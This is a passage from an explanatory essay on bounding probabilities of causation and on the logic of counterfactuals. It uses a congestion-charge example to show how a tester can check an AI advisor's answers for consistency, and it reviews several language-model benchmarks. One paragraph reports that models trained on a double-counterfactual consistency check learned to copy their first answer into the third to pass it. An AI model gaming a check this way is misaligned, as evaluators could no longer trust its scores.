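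The lower limit also equals 1 − 1/RR, where RR is the relative risk, the rate with the charge divided by the rate without it, here 0.7/0.4 = 1.75. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often required a relative risk above 2 before holding someone responsible for a harm. Without confounding, a relative risk above 2 guarantees that the cause was more likely than not to have been necessary, but a lower one doesn't rule this out. A relative risk of 1.75 would fail the courts' test, yet the charge could still have been necessary in six out of seven of the cities that met the target with it.

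The opposite case is a city that had no charge and missed the target. Tian and Pearl use "probability of sufficiency" for the chance that such a city would have met the target with the charge. Each of these cities is either the "helped" or the "never meets" type. Those two types make up 0.6 of all cities, so the limits are 0.3/0.6 = 0.5 and 0.6/0.6 = 1.

An advisor can stay within all three ranges and still contradict itself. After a lottery,

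P(makes the difference) = 0.7 × P(necessary) = 0.6 × P(sufficient)

so an advisor that says the charge makes the difference in 35% of cities must put the probability of necessity at 0.50 and the probability of sufficiency at about 0.58. If it tells a mayor that the charge was 80% likely to have been necessary, it has contradicted its own 35%, although 0.80 is a possible answer by itself. A tester can therefore learn more by asking for all three numbers in separate sessions than by comparing each one with its range.

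### Adding the record of what councils chose

The limits so far concern cities that had the charge, or went without it, because of a lottery. A council that rejected the charge had its reasons, and those reasons may be related to its type. This makes the problem harder, but it also provides extra information. Tian and Pearl show how much it can add with an invented lawsuit over a death that a painkiller may have caused. The following are deaths per 1,000 patients:

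| | Took the drug | Did not take it |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | 16 | 14 |
| Patients who chose for themselves | 2 | 28 |

The manufacturer points to the trial, in which the drug made little difference. By itself, the trial puts no limits on the probability that the drug was necessary for the death of a patient who chose to take it. Combined with the second row, it puts that probability at exactly 100%. According to the trial, 1.4% of all patients would die without the drug. Half of the patients who chose for themselves avoided the drug, and 2.8% of that half died. Those deaths equal 1.4% of all patients, so they account for everyone who would die without the drug. None of the users would have died without it, so the drug must have caused every death among them.

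The numbers are contrived, as Tian and Pearl say, and the conclusion is sensitive to small changes in them. If the trial had found 15 deaths per 1,000 without the drug instead of 14, the limits would be 0% and 100%. Real trials and city records are rarely precise enough to rule out such a small difference, so a tester should recalculate the limits with slightly different rates before calling an answer impossible.

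The same data also show why a city that has gone without a charge can't use a rate from elsewhere. A patient who avoided the drug and survived may want to know how likely they would have been to die if they had taken it. That probability lies between 0.2% and 3.1%. Neither the 0.2% death rate of voluntary users nor the 1.6% rate in the trial answers the question, because avoiding the drug and surviving are both evidence about the patient's type.

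Using this answer to decide whether to start the drug now requires also assuming that a patient's type stays the same over time. Tian and Pearl think this is reasonable for a patient's genes but less so for economic systems, which outside shocks keep changing. A city that the charge would have helped in 2021 might meet its target without the charge a few years later, once more of its cars are electric. An advisor can therefore give different answers about 2021 and next year without contradicting itself.

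### Assuming that the charge never hurts

A single assumption can reduce each of these ranges to one number. If the charge never causes a city to miss its target, the "hurt" share s is 0. The charge then makes the difference in exactly 30% of the cities in the lottery, the probability of necessity is 0.43, and the probability of sufficiency is 0.50. Balke and Pearl add such assumptions to the linear program as constraints. In the party example, the constraint would be that Bob is never spiteful.

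The check then tests the assumption along with the answers. Suppose an advisor accepts the lottery results, says the charge makes the difference in 55% of cities, and agrees that it never hurts. These statements can't all be true, but the advisor could become consistent by changing its answer to 30% or by giving up the assumption that the charge never hurts. That assumption may well be wrong, because a charge could push traffic onto a ring road beside the monitor used to judge whether the city meets its target.

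Records of voluntary choices can show that the assumption is false. If the charge never hurts, the share of cities that meet the target when councils choose for themselves must lie between the 40% rate with no charges and the 70% rate with charges everywhere. Suppose the actual share is 75%. Even if every council chose perfectly, only 70% plus the "hurt" share could meet the target, so the charge must hurt at least 5% of cities. The charge then makes the difference in at least 35% of cities, and an advisor that says 0.30 fails a check that it would have passed on the lottery results alone. Tian and Pearl mention that such a mismatch could also arise because the trial and the records cover different populations. For instance, the cities in the lottery might be larger than the rest.

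Weaker assumptions can narrow the ranges without reducing them to single values. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) adds the known parts of a causal diagram to the linear program, which excludes some mixes of types.

### Why more trials do not narrow the range

A larger lottery would measure the 70% and the 40% more precisely, but the range from 0.3 to 0.6 would remain. Its width equals the smallest of the four rates in the trial, which are 70% and 30% with the charge and 40% and 60% without it. Unless we make further assumptions, the range narrows to a single value only if one of those rates is zero, for example because every city with the charge meets the target.

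*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three layers of questions: what people observe, what would happen if someone intervened, and what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Its causal hierarchy theorem concerns structural causal models, which are sets of equations that determine each variable from its causes and from background factors. For almost every such model, there is another that gives the same answers to all questions in a lower layer but different answers to some in a higher one. If someone picked a model at random from any smooth distribution, the chance of picking an exception would be zero.

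One of their examples uses a treatment that half of the patients take, apparently at random. Half of those who take it recover, as do half of those who don't, and a trial gives the same result. This could happen in at least two ways. The treatment might do nothing, so that half of the patients always recover and the other half never do. Or half of the patients might recover only with the treatment and the other half only without it. A patient who took the treatment and died would have died anyway in the first case, but would have survived without the treatment in the second. No trial of the treatment, however large, can distinguish the two cases.

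A wide range from the linear program therefore correctly describes what the trial leaves open. Bareinboim and colleagues add that their theorem doesn't rule out causal inference, since assumptions can supply what the data lack. An advisor that gives a much narrower range than the program should be able to name the assumption it relies on, so that the council can examine it.

Comparing more policies leaves more room for disagreement. *WorldKernel* (Rovai, 2026) gives an example with three options, which could be the charge, cheaper buses and a ban on older diesel cars. Suppose half of all cities would meet the target under each option, and a quarter would meet it under both options in any given pair. Then a quarter of cities might meet it under all three options and the rest under exactly one. Alternatively, no city might meet it under all three, with a quarter failing under every option and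 the rest succeeding under exactly two. Checks on single options and pairs can't distinguish these cases. The number of types also doubles with each option, reaching 1,024 for ten, so Rovai proposes a faster calculation that gives valid but sometimes looser limits.

### How models answer

Rovai also tested a language model against limits of this kind, using 300 artificial causal systems. The model did well when the data determined the answer, but it still gave a single number when the data allowed a range, and in 28% of the systems that number was impossible. In one worked case, 0.286 and 0.500 both fitted the data, and the model answered 0.40.

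The results do not fully support Rovai's conclusion that prediction cannot represent this kind of uncertainty. A single number is a contradiction only if it falls outside the range that the lottery results allow, so an advisor that thinks charges rarely hurt can coherently say 0.35 after the lottery. To find out whether the advisor knows how much its answer depends on that belief, a tester could ask for the lowest and highest values that the lottery results allow and compare them with 0.3 and 0.6.

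Most other tests of counterfactual reasoning use questions with known answers. Double counterfactual consistency, which Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Better Think Thrice*, introduced in February 2026, needs no answer key. It has three steps:

1. The model answers a question, such as how much a shop earns from 12 pens at £2 each.
2. The model changes something in the question, such as the price, and answers the new version.
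3. The model reverses the change and answers again.

The model passes if its first and third answers agree. Lin and colleagues ran this test on six small open models from the Llama, Phi and Qwen families. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, most models were accurate more often than consistent. Lin and colleagues attribute this to memorised answers. On CruxEval, which asks about short computer programs, the models were generally more consistent than accurate. On harder competition maths, the models did poorly on both measures.

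Lin and colleagues also used the check as a filter, asking again until the first and third answers agreed. This took about four attempts on average. It clearly improved accuracy on GSM8K problems with an added "what if" condition, but had little or no benefit on the original problems. On altered CruxEval problems, it improved accuracy for the Llama models and reduced it for some of the others.

The altered problems came from *RE-IMAGINE* (2025), which also measured how well models' answers reproduced the probabilities of necessity and sufficiency in simplified maths problems. Across 50 examples, OpenAI's o1 did best and GPT-4 was among the worst.

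Double counterfactual consistency has two weaknesses as a check on policy advice. The model normally works through all three steps in one response, so it can copy its first answer into the third. Lin and colleagues found that models trained to pass the check could learn this shortcut, and they suggest running the steps in separate sessions when copying would matter. The check also doesn't examine the middle answer. Imagining a charge and then removing it brings the council back to the same city, whatever the charge would have done there. An advisor that estimates the charge makes the difference in 20% of cities can therefore pass as easily as one that estimates 35%.

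*CoBe*, a 2026 benchmark by Raghavan, Hwang and colleagues, examines what a model changes when asked to rewrite a short story as if one event had been different. It has 2,377 stories, each with one such request. GPT-5.4-Pro produced a valid rewrite 55.7% of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro 53.7% and Claude Opus 4.7 52.4%. Gemma-27B, a much smaller open model, reached 48.5%. The scoring is strict, because one wrong detail makes the whole rewrite invalid. Some items depend on background assumptions. In one, rain cancels a boy's football practice, and the expected rewrite with badminton instead of football assumes an indoor court.

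The most common error was to alter events that the imagined change could not have affected. In one story, a surgeon sees a fracture on a scan and schedules an operation. Asked what would have happened if the surgeon had recommended physiotherapy, Claude removed the fracture from the story. In another, a professor has noticed that the sky is always clear after he listens to classical music on the way to the observatory. One night he drives in silence and clouds hide a comet. Asked what would have happened if he had played music, Gemini described a clear sky.

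One of the checks on the council's advisor could miss this error. In the grant example, the right answer about a rejected charge is 0.30, because a council that rejects the charge probably has no grant. An advisor that adds the grant to fit the imagined adoption, as Claude removed the fracture to fit the physiotherapy, would say 0.60. If it also says 0.60 for both an adopted and an imposed charge, its answers satisfy the three-part identity. The tester would then need to ask separate questions about the grant and use the back-door formula to find the mistake.

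Models do better at following stated rules, at least when given a procedure for doing so. *CounterBench*, by Chen, Singh and colleagues, has 1,200 yes-or-no questions about chains of five to nine events, with invented names so that models can't rely on prior knowledge. Its scores, published in 2026, are for models from 2024 and earlier. With a plain prompt, GPT-4o got 52.8% right and DeepSeek-V3 51.9%, where guessing would give 50%. A procedure that made them write out the causal links, apply the change, follow its consequences and check the result raised these scores to 89.4% and 91.8%. But the rules in each question allow only one correct answer, whereas the results of a lottery among cities are consistent with a range of answers.

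Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of What If*, tested newer models on 220 questions that have no single correct answer, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never become common. They scored the explanation instead of the conclusion. Half of the score is the share of causal steps that the response supports, and the other half measures how well it covers the relevant mechanisms and constraints. GPT-5.5 scored 64.6% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.1%. All six models supported a smaller share of their causal steps on questions about history and society (57% for GPT-5.5) than on scientific and technical ones (73%). Wang and colleagues warn that the causal-step half of the score doesn't establish whether the causal claims are true. An advisor could support each step in its explanation of how a rejected charge would have cleaned the city's air, and the explanation could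 still be false.

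## Whether a counterfactual has a truth value, and which checks depend on it

The limits on what a rejected charge would have caused rest on the assumption that every city definitely would or would not have met its target with the charge. Many philosophers doubt that there is always such a fact. The assumption is common, however. Hájek points out in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals* that even the idea that the right action is the one with the best consequences assumes there are facts about what the other actions would have led to. The dispute matters to a tester because it changes which answers contradict each other.

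The simplest case is a fair coin that nobody ever tosses. Suppose tosses are pure chance, so nothing about the coin or its surroundings determines how it would land. Consider two claims: "if someone had tossed it, it would have landed heads" and "if someone had tossed it, it would have landed tails". Must their probabilities add up to 1?

### Three answers about the coin

Stalnaker's *A Theory of Conditionals* (1968) implies that either "if A, B would have happened" or "if A, B would not have happened" is true, a principle called conditional excluded middle. To evaluate "if A, then B", Stalnaker imagines a possible world in which A is true and which otherwise differs as little as possible from the actual one. The claim is true if B is true in that world and false if B is false there. Suppose a fair coin was never flipped. The rule selects a single world in which it was flipped, and in that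 world it lands either heads or tails, so either "if flipped, it would have landed heads" or "if flipped, it would have landed tails" is true. Each claim gets a probability of 0.5.

The philosopher David Lewis rejected the principle. According to *Ordering Semantics*, Stalnaker and Lewis can both count the claim as true if B holds in every closest world where A holds. They disagree about ties. Lewis allowed several worlds to be equally close, and a world where the coin lands heads seems no closer to ours than one where it lands tails. Neither result occurs in all of the closest worlds, so for him both claims are false and each has probability 0.

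A third answer, associated with the philosopher Brian Skyrms, is to give each claim the chance that the outcome would have had. If the advisor is unsure what that chance was, it takes an average:

P(if A, B would have happened) = Σₖ P(k) × (chance of B given A, if k is the case)

For the coin this again gives 0.5 and 0.5, but it doesn't require either claim to be true.

Much of the evidence for Stalnaker's answer comes from ordinary speech. Stalnaker observed that people deny "If Kennedy were alive today, we wouldn't be in this Vietnam mess" by saying that we would be. "No student would have passed if they had goofed off" also seems to mean the same as "every student would have failed if they had goofed off", as conditional excluded middle predicts.

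Todd, Rabern and Schwarz, in *Illusions of Commutativity*, reply that many other words behave the same way. "No student thinks they passed" sounds equivalent to "every student thinks they failed", but nobody concludes that every student must have an opinion. They also describe 100 identical coins that nobody tosses. If conditional excluded middle reflects real facts, there is a true list of how each coin would have landed, perhaps tails, heads, heads and so on. Nothing about the coins could explain why the first would have landed differently from the second, and nobody could discover the list.

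Stalnaker later offered a way to keep the principle without the list. "It would have landed heads or it would have landed tails" can be true on every acceptable choice of the closest world even if neither half is. Todd and colleagues consider this the best defence of the principle but object that it still lets people reason as if the list existed.

Judgments about probability favour the first and third answers. Most people would say there was a 50% chance that the coin would have landed heads, and Mandelkern uses such judgments in *Talking about worlds* to defend conditional excluded middle. Todd and colleagues concede that they have not yet answered this argument. It matters especially here because a council asks an advisor for probabilities, and an advisor that answered 0 whenever chance played a part would tell the council very little.

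Leitgeb (2012) counts a counterfactual as true if the outcome's chance, given the condition, is close to 1. But Hájek (2014) argues that high chance and truth are different things. A cut-off also creates a problem for consistency checks, because two claims can each count as true while the claim that combines them counts as false. Suppose a claim counts as true at a chance of 0.95 or more. "The city would have met its target" and "the city would have become quieter" could each have a chance of 0.95, while the chance of both outcomes together was only 0.90.

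### Denying a claim and asserting its opposite

Suppose the council has rejected the charge. If it had adopted the charge, opponents would have gone to court, and the case would have gone to one of two judges drawn by lot. One would have upheld the charge and the other would have struck it down. The advisor thinks there is a 10% chance that the city would have met its target under either judge, a 50% chance that it would have missed it under either, and a 40% chance that the result depended on a draw that never took place. The same beliefs lead to different answers:

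| Reading | "Would have met" | "Would have missed" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stalnaker | 0.30 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Lewis | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Chance | 0.30 | 0.70 | 1.00 |

The advisor in the middle row has not contradicted itself, though a negation check would report a serious contradiction. A bettor who bought a one-unit bet on each claim would pay 0.60 and seem sure to get 1 back, a gain of 0.40. But on Lewis's reading, the negation of "the city would have met its target" is "it is not the case that the city would have met its target", which has a probability of 0.90. "The city would have missed its target" is a stronger claim. Williamson (1988), in *Bivalence and subjunctive conditionals*, defends this distinction and agrees with Lewis. A tester who writes negations by inserting "not" into the second half of a sentence therefore assumes Stalnaker's reading or the chance reading.

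The word "might" creates the same difficulty. Lewis treated "it might have missed" as the denial of "it would have met", which again gives 0.90. If conditional excluded middle is also true, "might have missed" means the same as "would have missed". That seems wrong, since an untossed coin might have landed either way. Mandelkern keeps conditional excluded middle and gives up Lewis's link between "might" and "would". A tester shouldn't require the probabilities of "would have met" and "might have missed" to add up to 1 without first agreeing on what "might" means.

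Some gaps come from vague conditions. A standard example is "if the composers Bizet and Verdi had been compatriots", since Bizet might have been Italian or Verdi French. Shaffer (2016), in *What If Bizet and Verdi Had Been Compatriots?*, argues that Stalnaker has to treat such claims as vague, and that limits on what we know explain them more simply. A council can avoid much of this problem by stating the charge's price, hours and start date.

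Other rules of inference fail for both Stalnaker and Lewis. "If this match were struck, it would light" doesn't imply that it would light if it were soaked overnight and then struck. Similarly, an advisor can consistently say that the charge would have met the target, but that the charge combined with a bus strike would not. A tester also can't chain two counterfactuals together. In Stalnaker's example, if J. Edgar Hoover had been born a Russian, he would have been a communist, and if he were a communist, he would be a traitor. It doesn't follow that he would have been a traitor if he had been born a Russian. The consequence check on ordinary forecasts says that an event can't be more probable than something it implies. This check applies to a counterfactual's outcome but not to its condition.

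### Why "the target, given the charge" is not an event

Conditional forecasts seem safer, because a called-off bet gives them a clear price. It is tempting to treat "the city will meet its target if the council adopts the charge" as an event with a probability of 0.60 and put it through the same checks as any other event. Stalnaker (1970), in *Probability and Conditionals*, connected the meaning of "if" with conditional probability, and the natural way to make that connection is an equation:

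P(if A, C) = P(C | A)

Lewis's *Philosophical Papers Volume II* reprints a 1976 proof that this equation has absurd consequences if the conditional "if A, C" is an ordinary proposition. Let A be "the council adopts the charge" and C be "the city meets its target", and suppose the city could either meet or miss its target if the council adopts the charge.

1. If "if A, C" is a proposition, the law of total probability applies to it: P(if A, C) = P(C) × P(if A, C | C) + P(not C) × P(if A, C | not C).
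2. The equation should hold for any reasonable set of beliefs, including those of an advisor that has just learned that C is true. For that advisor, the probability of "if A, C" is P(C | A and C), which is 1.
3. It should also hold for an advisor that has just learned that C is false. The probability is then P(C | A and not C), which is 0.
4. Putting these values into the first line gives P(if A, C) = P(C) × 1 + P(not C) × 0 = P(C).
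5. By the original equation, P(C | A) = P(C).

The council's decision could then never be evidence about the air, and the same would be true of almost any condition and outcome. Suppose the advisor gives adoption a 0.5 chance, and the city a 0.60 chance of meeting its target with adoption and 0.20 without. The overall chance of meeting the target is 0.40, but the proof would require it to equal the 0.60 chance with adoption.

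One of several responses is to deny the first step, as the philosopher Ernest Adams did by holding that a conditional is not a proposition. People judge it by supposing that the condition holds and asking how likely the outcome would then be. Called-off bets fit this view well because they can end in a win, a loss or a refund, whereas a bet on an event can only win or lose.

Bacon (2014), in *Stalnaker's Thesis in Context*, instead blocks the second step. On his account, what "if A, C" expresses depends on the evidence that is relevant in the conversation, so once an advisor has learned C, it uses the same words to express a different proposition. Bacon shows that a version of the equation that allows for this is consistent. *Triviality For Restrictor Conditionals* calls appeals to context a well-known strategy, but an implausible one for the theory of "if" that it examines. Fitelson (2019),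 in *How to model the probabilities of conditionals*, objects that the argument sets too high a standard for what counts as a requirement of rationality, one that Lewis later abandoned in other contexts. Lewis himself responded to the argument by giving up the equation.

Whichever response is right, a tester who treats the conditional forecast as an event will get false alarms. For example, software might store "the city meets its target if the council adopts the charge" as event E. The advisor gives E a probability of 0.60, or 1 supposing that the city meets its target and 0 supposing that it misses. These answers are all sensible. But if the probability that the city meets its target is 0.40, the expected-evidence check requires P(E) to be 0.40 × 1 + 0.60 × 0 = 0.40, so the software reports an error of 20 percentage points.

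The "and" check fails in a similar way. If rejection has a probability of 0.5 and E has a probability of 0.60, the two together must have a probability of at least 0.1. But if the council rejects the charge, the bet on E is off, so that 0.1 is not the probability of any outcome.

The tester can avoid these errors by keeping the condition fixed and applying the checks to the outcomes. If the council adopts the charge, the chances of meeting and missing the target must add to 1, and the chance of both meeting it and reducing noise can't exceed the chance of either outcome. The product rule connects these conditional answers to the unconditional ones.

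The chance reading has its own triviality problem. Suppose "the coin would have landed heads" is a proposition, and its probability is 0.5 because everyone knows the coin is fair. An advisor that learned it was true would have to raise its probability to 1, but the coin is still fair, so the chance reading would still require 0.5. Leitgeb proves a triviality result for counterfactuals and concludes that there are two things to measure, which can't always be equal: how acceptable the outcome is on the supposition, and how probable it is that the whole claim is true.

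### Learning about a charge and imagining one

Lewis's alternative to conditioning is called imaging. An advisor who conditions on the council adopting the charge discards every possibility in which the council rejects it and scales up the probabilities of the rest. An advisor who images on adoption instead moves the probability of each possibility in which the council rejects the charge to the nearest possibility in which the council adopts it. Lewis showed that the probability of Stalnaker's conditional "if A, C" equals the probability of C after imaging on A.

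The grant example shows the difference. In it, a city with the charge has a 0.7 chance of meeting its target if it has the grant and a 0.2 chance if it doesn't. Suppose each possibility's nearest counterpart has the same grant status as the possibility itself.

| Possibility | At first | After conditioning on adoption | After imaging on adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopts, has grant | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
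| Adopts, no grant | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Rejects, has grant | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Rejects, no grant | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| Chance of meeting the target with the charge | | 0.60 | 0.45 |

Conditioning treats adoption as evidence of the grant. Imaging leaves the grant's probability at 0.5 and gives 0.45, the same answer as imposing the charge by lottery. If several counterparts are equally near, or chance decides the outcome in them, the advisor has to divide the probability among them. Lewis's objection to conditional excluded middle doesn't rule this out, but the result is no longer the probability that "the city would have met its target" is true.

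The match with the lottery depends on which world counts as nearest. If a city rejected the charge because it had no grant, the nearest world in which it adopted the charge might seem to be one where it had the grant, rather than one where it adopted the charge against all its usual reasons. Stalnaker warned that the logic of conditionals, even combined with all the facts, may not settle which world to select.

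### Would the council also have had the grant?

A counterfactual backtracks if assuming its condition also means changing the earlier events that would have led to it. An advisor asked what would have happened if the council had adopted the charge may leave everything before the vote as it was. Or it may backtrack, reasoning that the council would have adopted the charge only if it had the grant, and so assume that it had the grant.

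For a council that rejected the charge, the chance of the grant is 0.2. If the advisor keeps it there, the answer is 0.30, as before. If the advisor imagines the usual circumstances in which the council adopts charges, the chance of the grant is 0.8 and the answer is 0.60. Neither answer is a mistake in itself. The first describes what the charge would have done for the city as it was. The second would suit a historian asking what the city would probably have been like had it been the kind of city that adopted the charge. To advise the council on whether rejecting the charge left the city worse off, the advisor needs the first.

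A tester can find out which question the advisor answered by asking one more: "If the council had adopted the charge, would the city have had the grant?" An answer of 0.2 is consistent with 0.30, and an answer of 0.8 is consistent with 0.60. An advisor that says 0.2 and 0.60 has contradicted itself, unless it names some other earlier difference.

It isn't always obvious how to hold the past fixed. In *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking*, Gallow considers a world whose laws and initial conditions determine every choice. According to standard theories, if you had chosen differently in such a world, either a law of nature would have been broken or the initial conditions would have been different. Gallow thinks both answers are wrong when we mean to hold fixed everything that doesn't causally depend on the choice.

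A council needs only a practical version of that rule. If we suppose that one councillor had changed sides in the final vote, the grant, the election and the bus fleet stay as they were, but all three may change if we suppose that the city had elected a council that wanted a charge.

The question should also state that the council rejected the charge, because "if the council had adopted it" doesn't always imply this. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a speaker says that if Jones had taken arsenic, he would have shown exactly the symptoms he is showing now. The speaker may be arguing that Jones did take arsenic. An advisor that doesn't know how the council voted can similarly read the question as leaving open whether the charge was adopted, and answer 0.45 where the tester expected 0.30.

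### Dawid's objection to joining two outcomes

A tester can fix what "would" means and still ask about something no evidence could reveal. In *Causal Inference without Counterfactuals*, Dawid (2000) argues that nobody can observe counterfactual outcomes or test assumptions about them, although conclusions may depend on those assumptions. In his view, statisticians don't need counterfactuals to predict the effects of a treatment.

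Dawid separates two questions about aspirin. "I have a headache. Will aspirin help?" is about the effect of a cause, and we can answer it by comparing people who take aspirin with people who don't. "My headache has gone. Was it because I took aspirin?" is about the cause of an effect, and it involves two potential outcomes for the same person, with aspirin and without it. The council's equivalent questions are whether to adopt the charge and whether the charge caused last year's success.

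Dawid also holds that two models should lead to the same conclusions if no observation can tell them apart. In the lottery example, 70% of cities met the target with the charge and 40% without it, so the charge could have made the difference in anywhere from 30% to 60% of cities. By Dawid's principle, a council's decision shouldn't depend on where in that range the true figure lies.

The objection doesn't apply to every question about a rejected policy. *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested* (2012), which replies to Dawid, notes that the effect of a yes-or-no treatment on people who went untreated can be worked out without extra assumptions. The three-part identity shows how. If a lottery gives 0.45 for imposed charges, and records show that half of councils adopt the charge and 60% of those meet the target, then cities that rejected it would have met the target at a rate of

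(0.45 − 0.5 × 0.60) / 0.5 = 0.30

So evidence from many cities could show that an advisor's probability of 0.30 is wrong, although evidence from one city could not. This question involves only the potential outcome under the charge. The claim "The charge would have made the difference" also involves the outcome without the charge, and the evidence still allows a range of probabilities for that claim.

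Pearl (2000), in *The Logic of Counterfactuals in Causal Inference*, replies that even claims about both outcomes can be tested. If aspirin cured someone's last headache, it should be more likely than average to help with the next one, and researchers can check this by following the same people through many headaches. The test works only if people respond consistently over time, which is a safer assumption for headaches than for a city's air.

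A claim about two potential outcomes can have practical consequences that do not test it. For example, whether the charge was probably necessary could decide who receives compensation, but paying the compensation would not reveal whether the claim was true. Pearl also argues that mistakes about such a claim are harmless if it has no practical consequences, and that any consequences it does have provide a test, but the second point does not hold in the compensation case.

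His more persuasive reply is that scientists often reason with things they can't observe directly, and that a language that can express untestable questions can also show which assumptions would make them testable. For example, a tester can sometimes refute the assumption that the charge never hurts a city by comparing the results of a lottery with the record of voluntary choices. *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) accepts that nobody can validate counterfactuals without assumptions but still defends building a theory of them.

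The dispute continues in medicine. In *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, Dawid and Senn (2023) call an approach that Pearl and others developed for choosing individual patients' treatments "dangerously misguided".

### What changes if chance is real

Pearl's method assumes that hidden factors determine each outcome, so every city has a response type. In *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*, Beckers (2025) agrees with Dawid that such factors may not exist, but thinks counterfactuals can still have probabilities. If a model includes every real cause of an outcome and some chance remains, the potential outcomes under two policies are independent given those causes, so what happened under one policy provides no further information about what would have happened under the other.

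In the lottery example, suppose every city has a 0.7 chance of meeting its target with the charge and a 0.4 chance without it, and no further cause distinguishes the cities. The probability that a city would meet its target with the charge but miss it without is then 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, rather than anywhere from 0.3 to 0.6. If a city with the charge met its target, the chance that it would have missed it without the charge is 0.6.

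These figures depend on no cause being missing. Suppose half of the cities have chances of 0.9 with the charge and 0.7 without, and the other half have 0.5 and 0.1. The averages are still 0.7 and 0.4, but the charge now makes the difference with probability 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 in the first group and 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 in the second, which averages 0.36. An advisor that says 0.42 and one that says 0.36 may agree about chance but disagree about whether the cities differ. Beckers acknowledges that complete lists of causes are hard to find, and suggests that the method suits systems people have built, such as computer programs.

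In *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025), Beckers asks what a language model would have replied to a different prompt. Suppose an AI advisor says "yes" 70% of the time to one wording and 40% of the time to another, and it has just said "yes" to the first. If its choice of words is a matter of chance, the probability that it would have said "yes" to the second wording is 0.40. But computers imitate chance with a number that a program generates. Suppose the advisor says "yes" whenever that number, which is between 0 and 1, is below 0.7 for the first wording and below 0.4 for the second. Its "yes" then shows that the number was below 0.7, so with the same number, the probability of "yes" to the second wording is 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57. The advisor behaves identically in both cases, and the probabilities differ only because the second calculation holds the generated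 number fixed.

### Which checks survive

The table compares five checks on answers about the charge. "Agree on the past" means the tester and the advisor must first agree on whether the grant stays as it was or changes with the council's decision.

| Check | Conditional forecast | Stalnaker | Lewis | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation: "would meet" and "would miss" add up to 1 | Holds | Holds | Fails | Holds |
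| Conjunction: "would meet and be quieter" lies within the limits that its two parts set | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Product rule: P(adopts) × P(would meet) = P(adopts and meets) | Holds | Agree on the past | Fails | Agree on the past |
| Total probability: P(would meet) is the average over "grant" and "no grant", weighted by the chance of each | Fails, unless the weights assume adoption | Holds | Holds | Holds |
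| Bounds on both potential outcomes after a lottery | Does not apply | Agree on the past | Fails | Agree on the past |

Whether the product rule holds depends on whether the past is held fixed. Before the vote, an advisor that lets the grant change with the decision gives 0.60, and 0.5 × 0.60 is 0.30, the correct probability of adopting the charge and meeting the target. An advisor that holds the grant fixed gives 0.45, and 0.5 × 0.45 is only 0.225, but it has made no mistake. The bounds require the grant to stay fixed, because a lottery shows what happens when charges are imposed. They fail on Lewis's reading, because a city whose outcomes depend on chance has no response type. Suppose every city had a 0.7 chance of meeting the target with the charge and a 0.4 chance without it. It would not be true of any city that it would meet the target with the charge and miss it without, so the share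 of cities helped would be 0, below the supposed minimum of 0.3.

Suppose the council rejected the charge. In separate sessions, the advisor gives a probability of 0.60 to the claim "Had the council adopted the charge in 2021, the city would have met its target in 2022" and 0.30 to the claim that the city would have missed it. The advisor also says there is a 0.2 chance that the city would have had the grant, and accepts the earlier chances of meeting the target with the charge, which were 0.7 with the grant and 0.2 without it.

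The first two answers add up to 0.90. This is a contradiction on Stalnaker's reading and on the chance reading, but not on Lewis's, where the missing 0.10 could belong to cases that chance would have decided. The 0.60 is wrong on all three readings. The answer about the grant shows that the advisor is holding the past fixed, so the city's average chance of meeting the target was 0.30. On Lewis's reading the claim is true only where the outcome was certain, so its probability can be lower than 0.30 but not higher.

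The tester can avoid the dispute about negation by asking for the chance: "Suppose one councillor had changed sides in the final vote and everything before it had stayed the same. What chance would the city have had of meeting its target?" Lewis could accept that a city would have had a 50% chance, even if "it would have met the target" and "it would have missed the target" are both false. The chances of meeting and missing must then add up to 1 on any reading. The rewording doesn't help with the claim that the charge would have made the difference. For that claim, the advisor still has to say what else distinguishes one city from another.

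## When two descriptions name the same policy

Asking for a probability makes it clearer what an advisor's answer means, but the tester also has to decide when two questions are equivalent. Most of the checks so far rely on some form of description invariance, the requirement that an answer not change when someone describes the same policy or outcome differently.

A claim about an effect compares two outcomes. If a is the policy, b is the alternative and y is the outcome, then

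effect on y of a rather than b = P(y | do(a)) − P(y | do(b))

Two descriptions must get the same answer if they pick out the same a, b and y, for the same city and year. The hard part is usually establishing that they do. Five kinds of change come up often in policy questions:

| Change | Example | Does a different answer prove an error? |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | "Introduce a congestion charge" or "start charging drivers to enter the centre" | Yes, if the wordings mean the same thing |
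| Complement | The chance of meeting the target, or of missing it | Yes for probabilities, no for percentage changes |
| Logically equivalent conditions | "If the council dropped the charge or the bus subsidy" or "if it did not keep both" | Yes for conditional forecasts, not always for counterfactuals |
| Splitting an outcome | "Miss the target" or a list of ways to miss it | Yes, if the listed alternatives can't overlap and cover every case |
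| Ways of carrying out a policy | "Cut traffic by a fifth" with a charge, or by closing roads | No |

### Rewording and complements

If an advisor gives different probabilities for two wordings that mean the same thing, at least one of them is wrong. But many apparent paraphrases differ in meaning. "Traffic in the centre", unlike "traffic entering the centre", includes residents who never cross the boundary. A charge of £10 a day costs the same as one of £50 a week only for people who drive in five days a week. An advisor that answers these differently may be responding correctly to the difference in meaning. Small differences between answers to true paraphrases may be noise, which the tester can separate from persistent contradictions by using several wordings, as Potash did.

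Complementary outcomes are easier to check. In the lottery among cities, 70% met the air-quality target with the charge and 40% without it, so 30% missed it with the charge and 60% without it. The charge therefore raises the share of cities that meet the target by 30 percentage points and lowers the share that miss it by the same amount. An advisor that gives 30 for the first effect and 20 for the second has made a mistake, whatever the true effect is.

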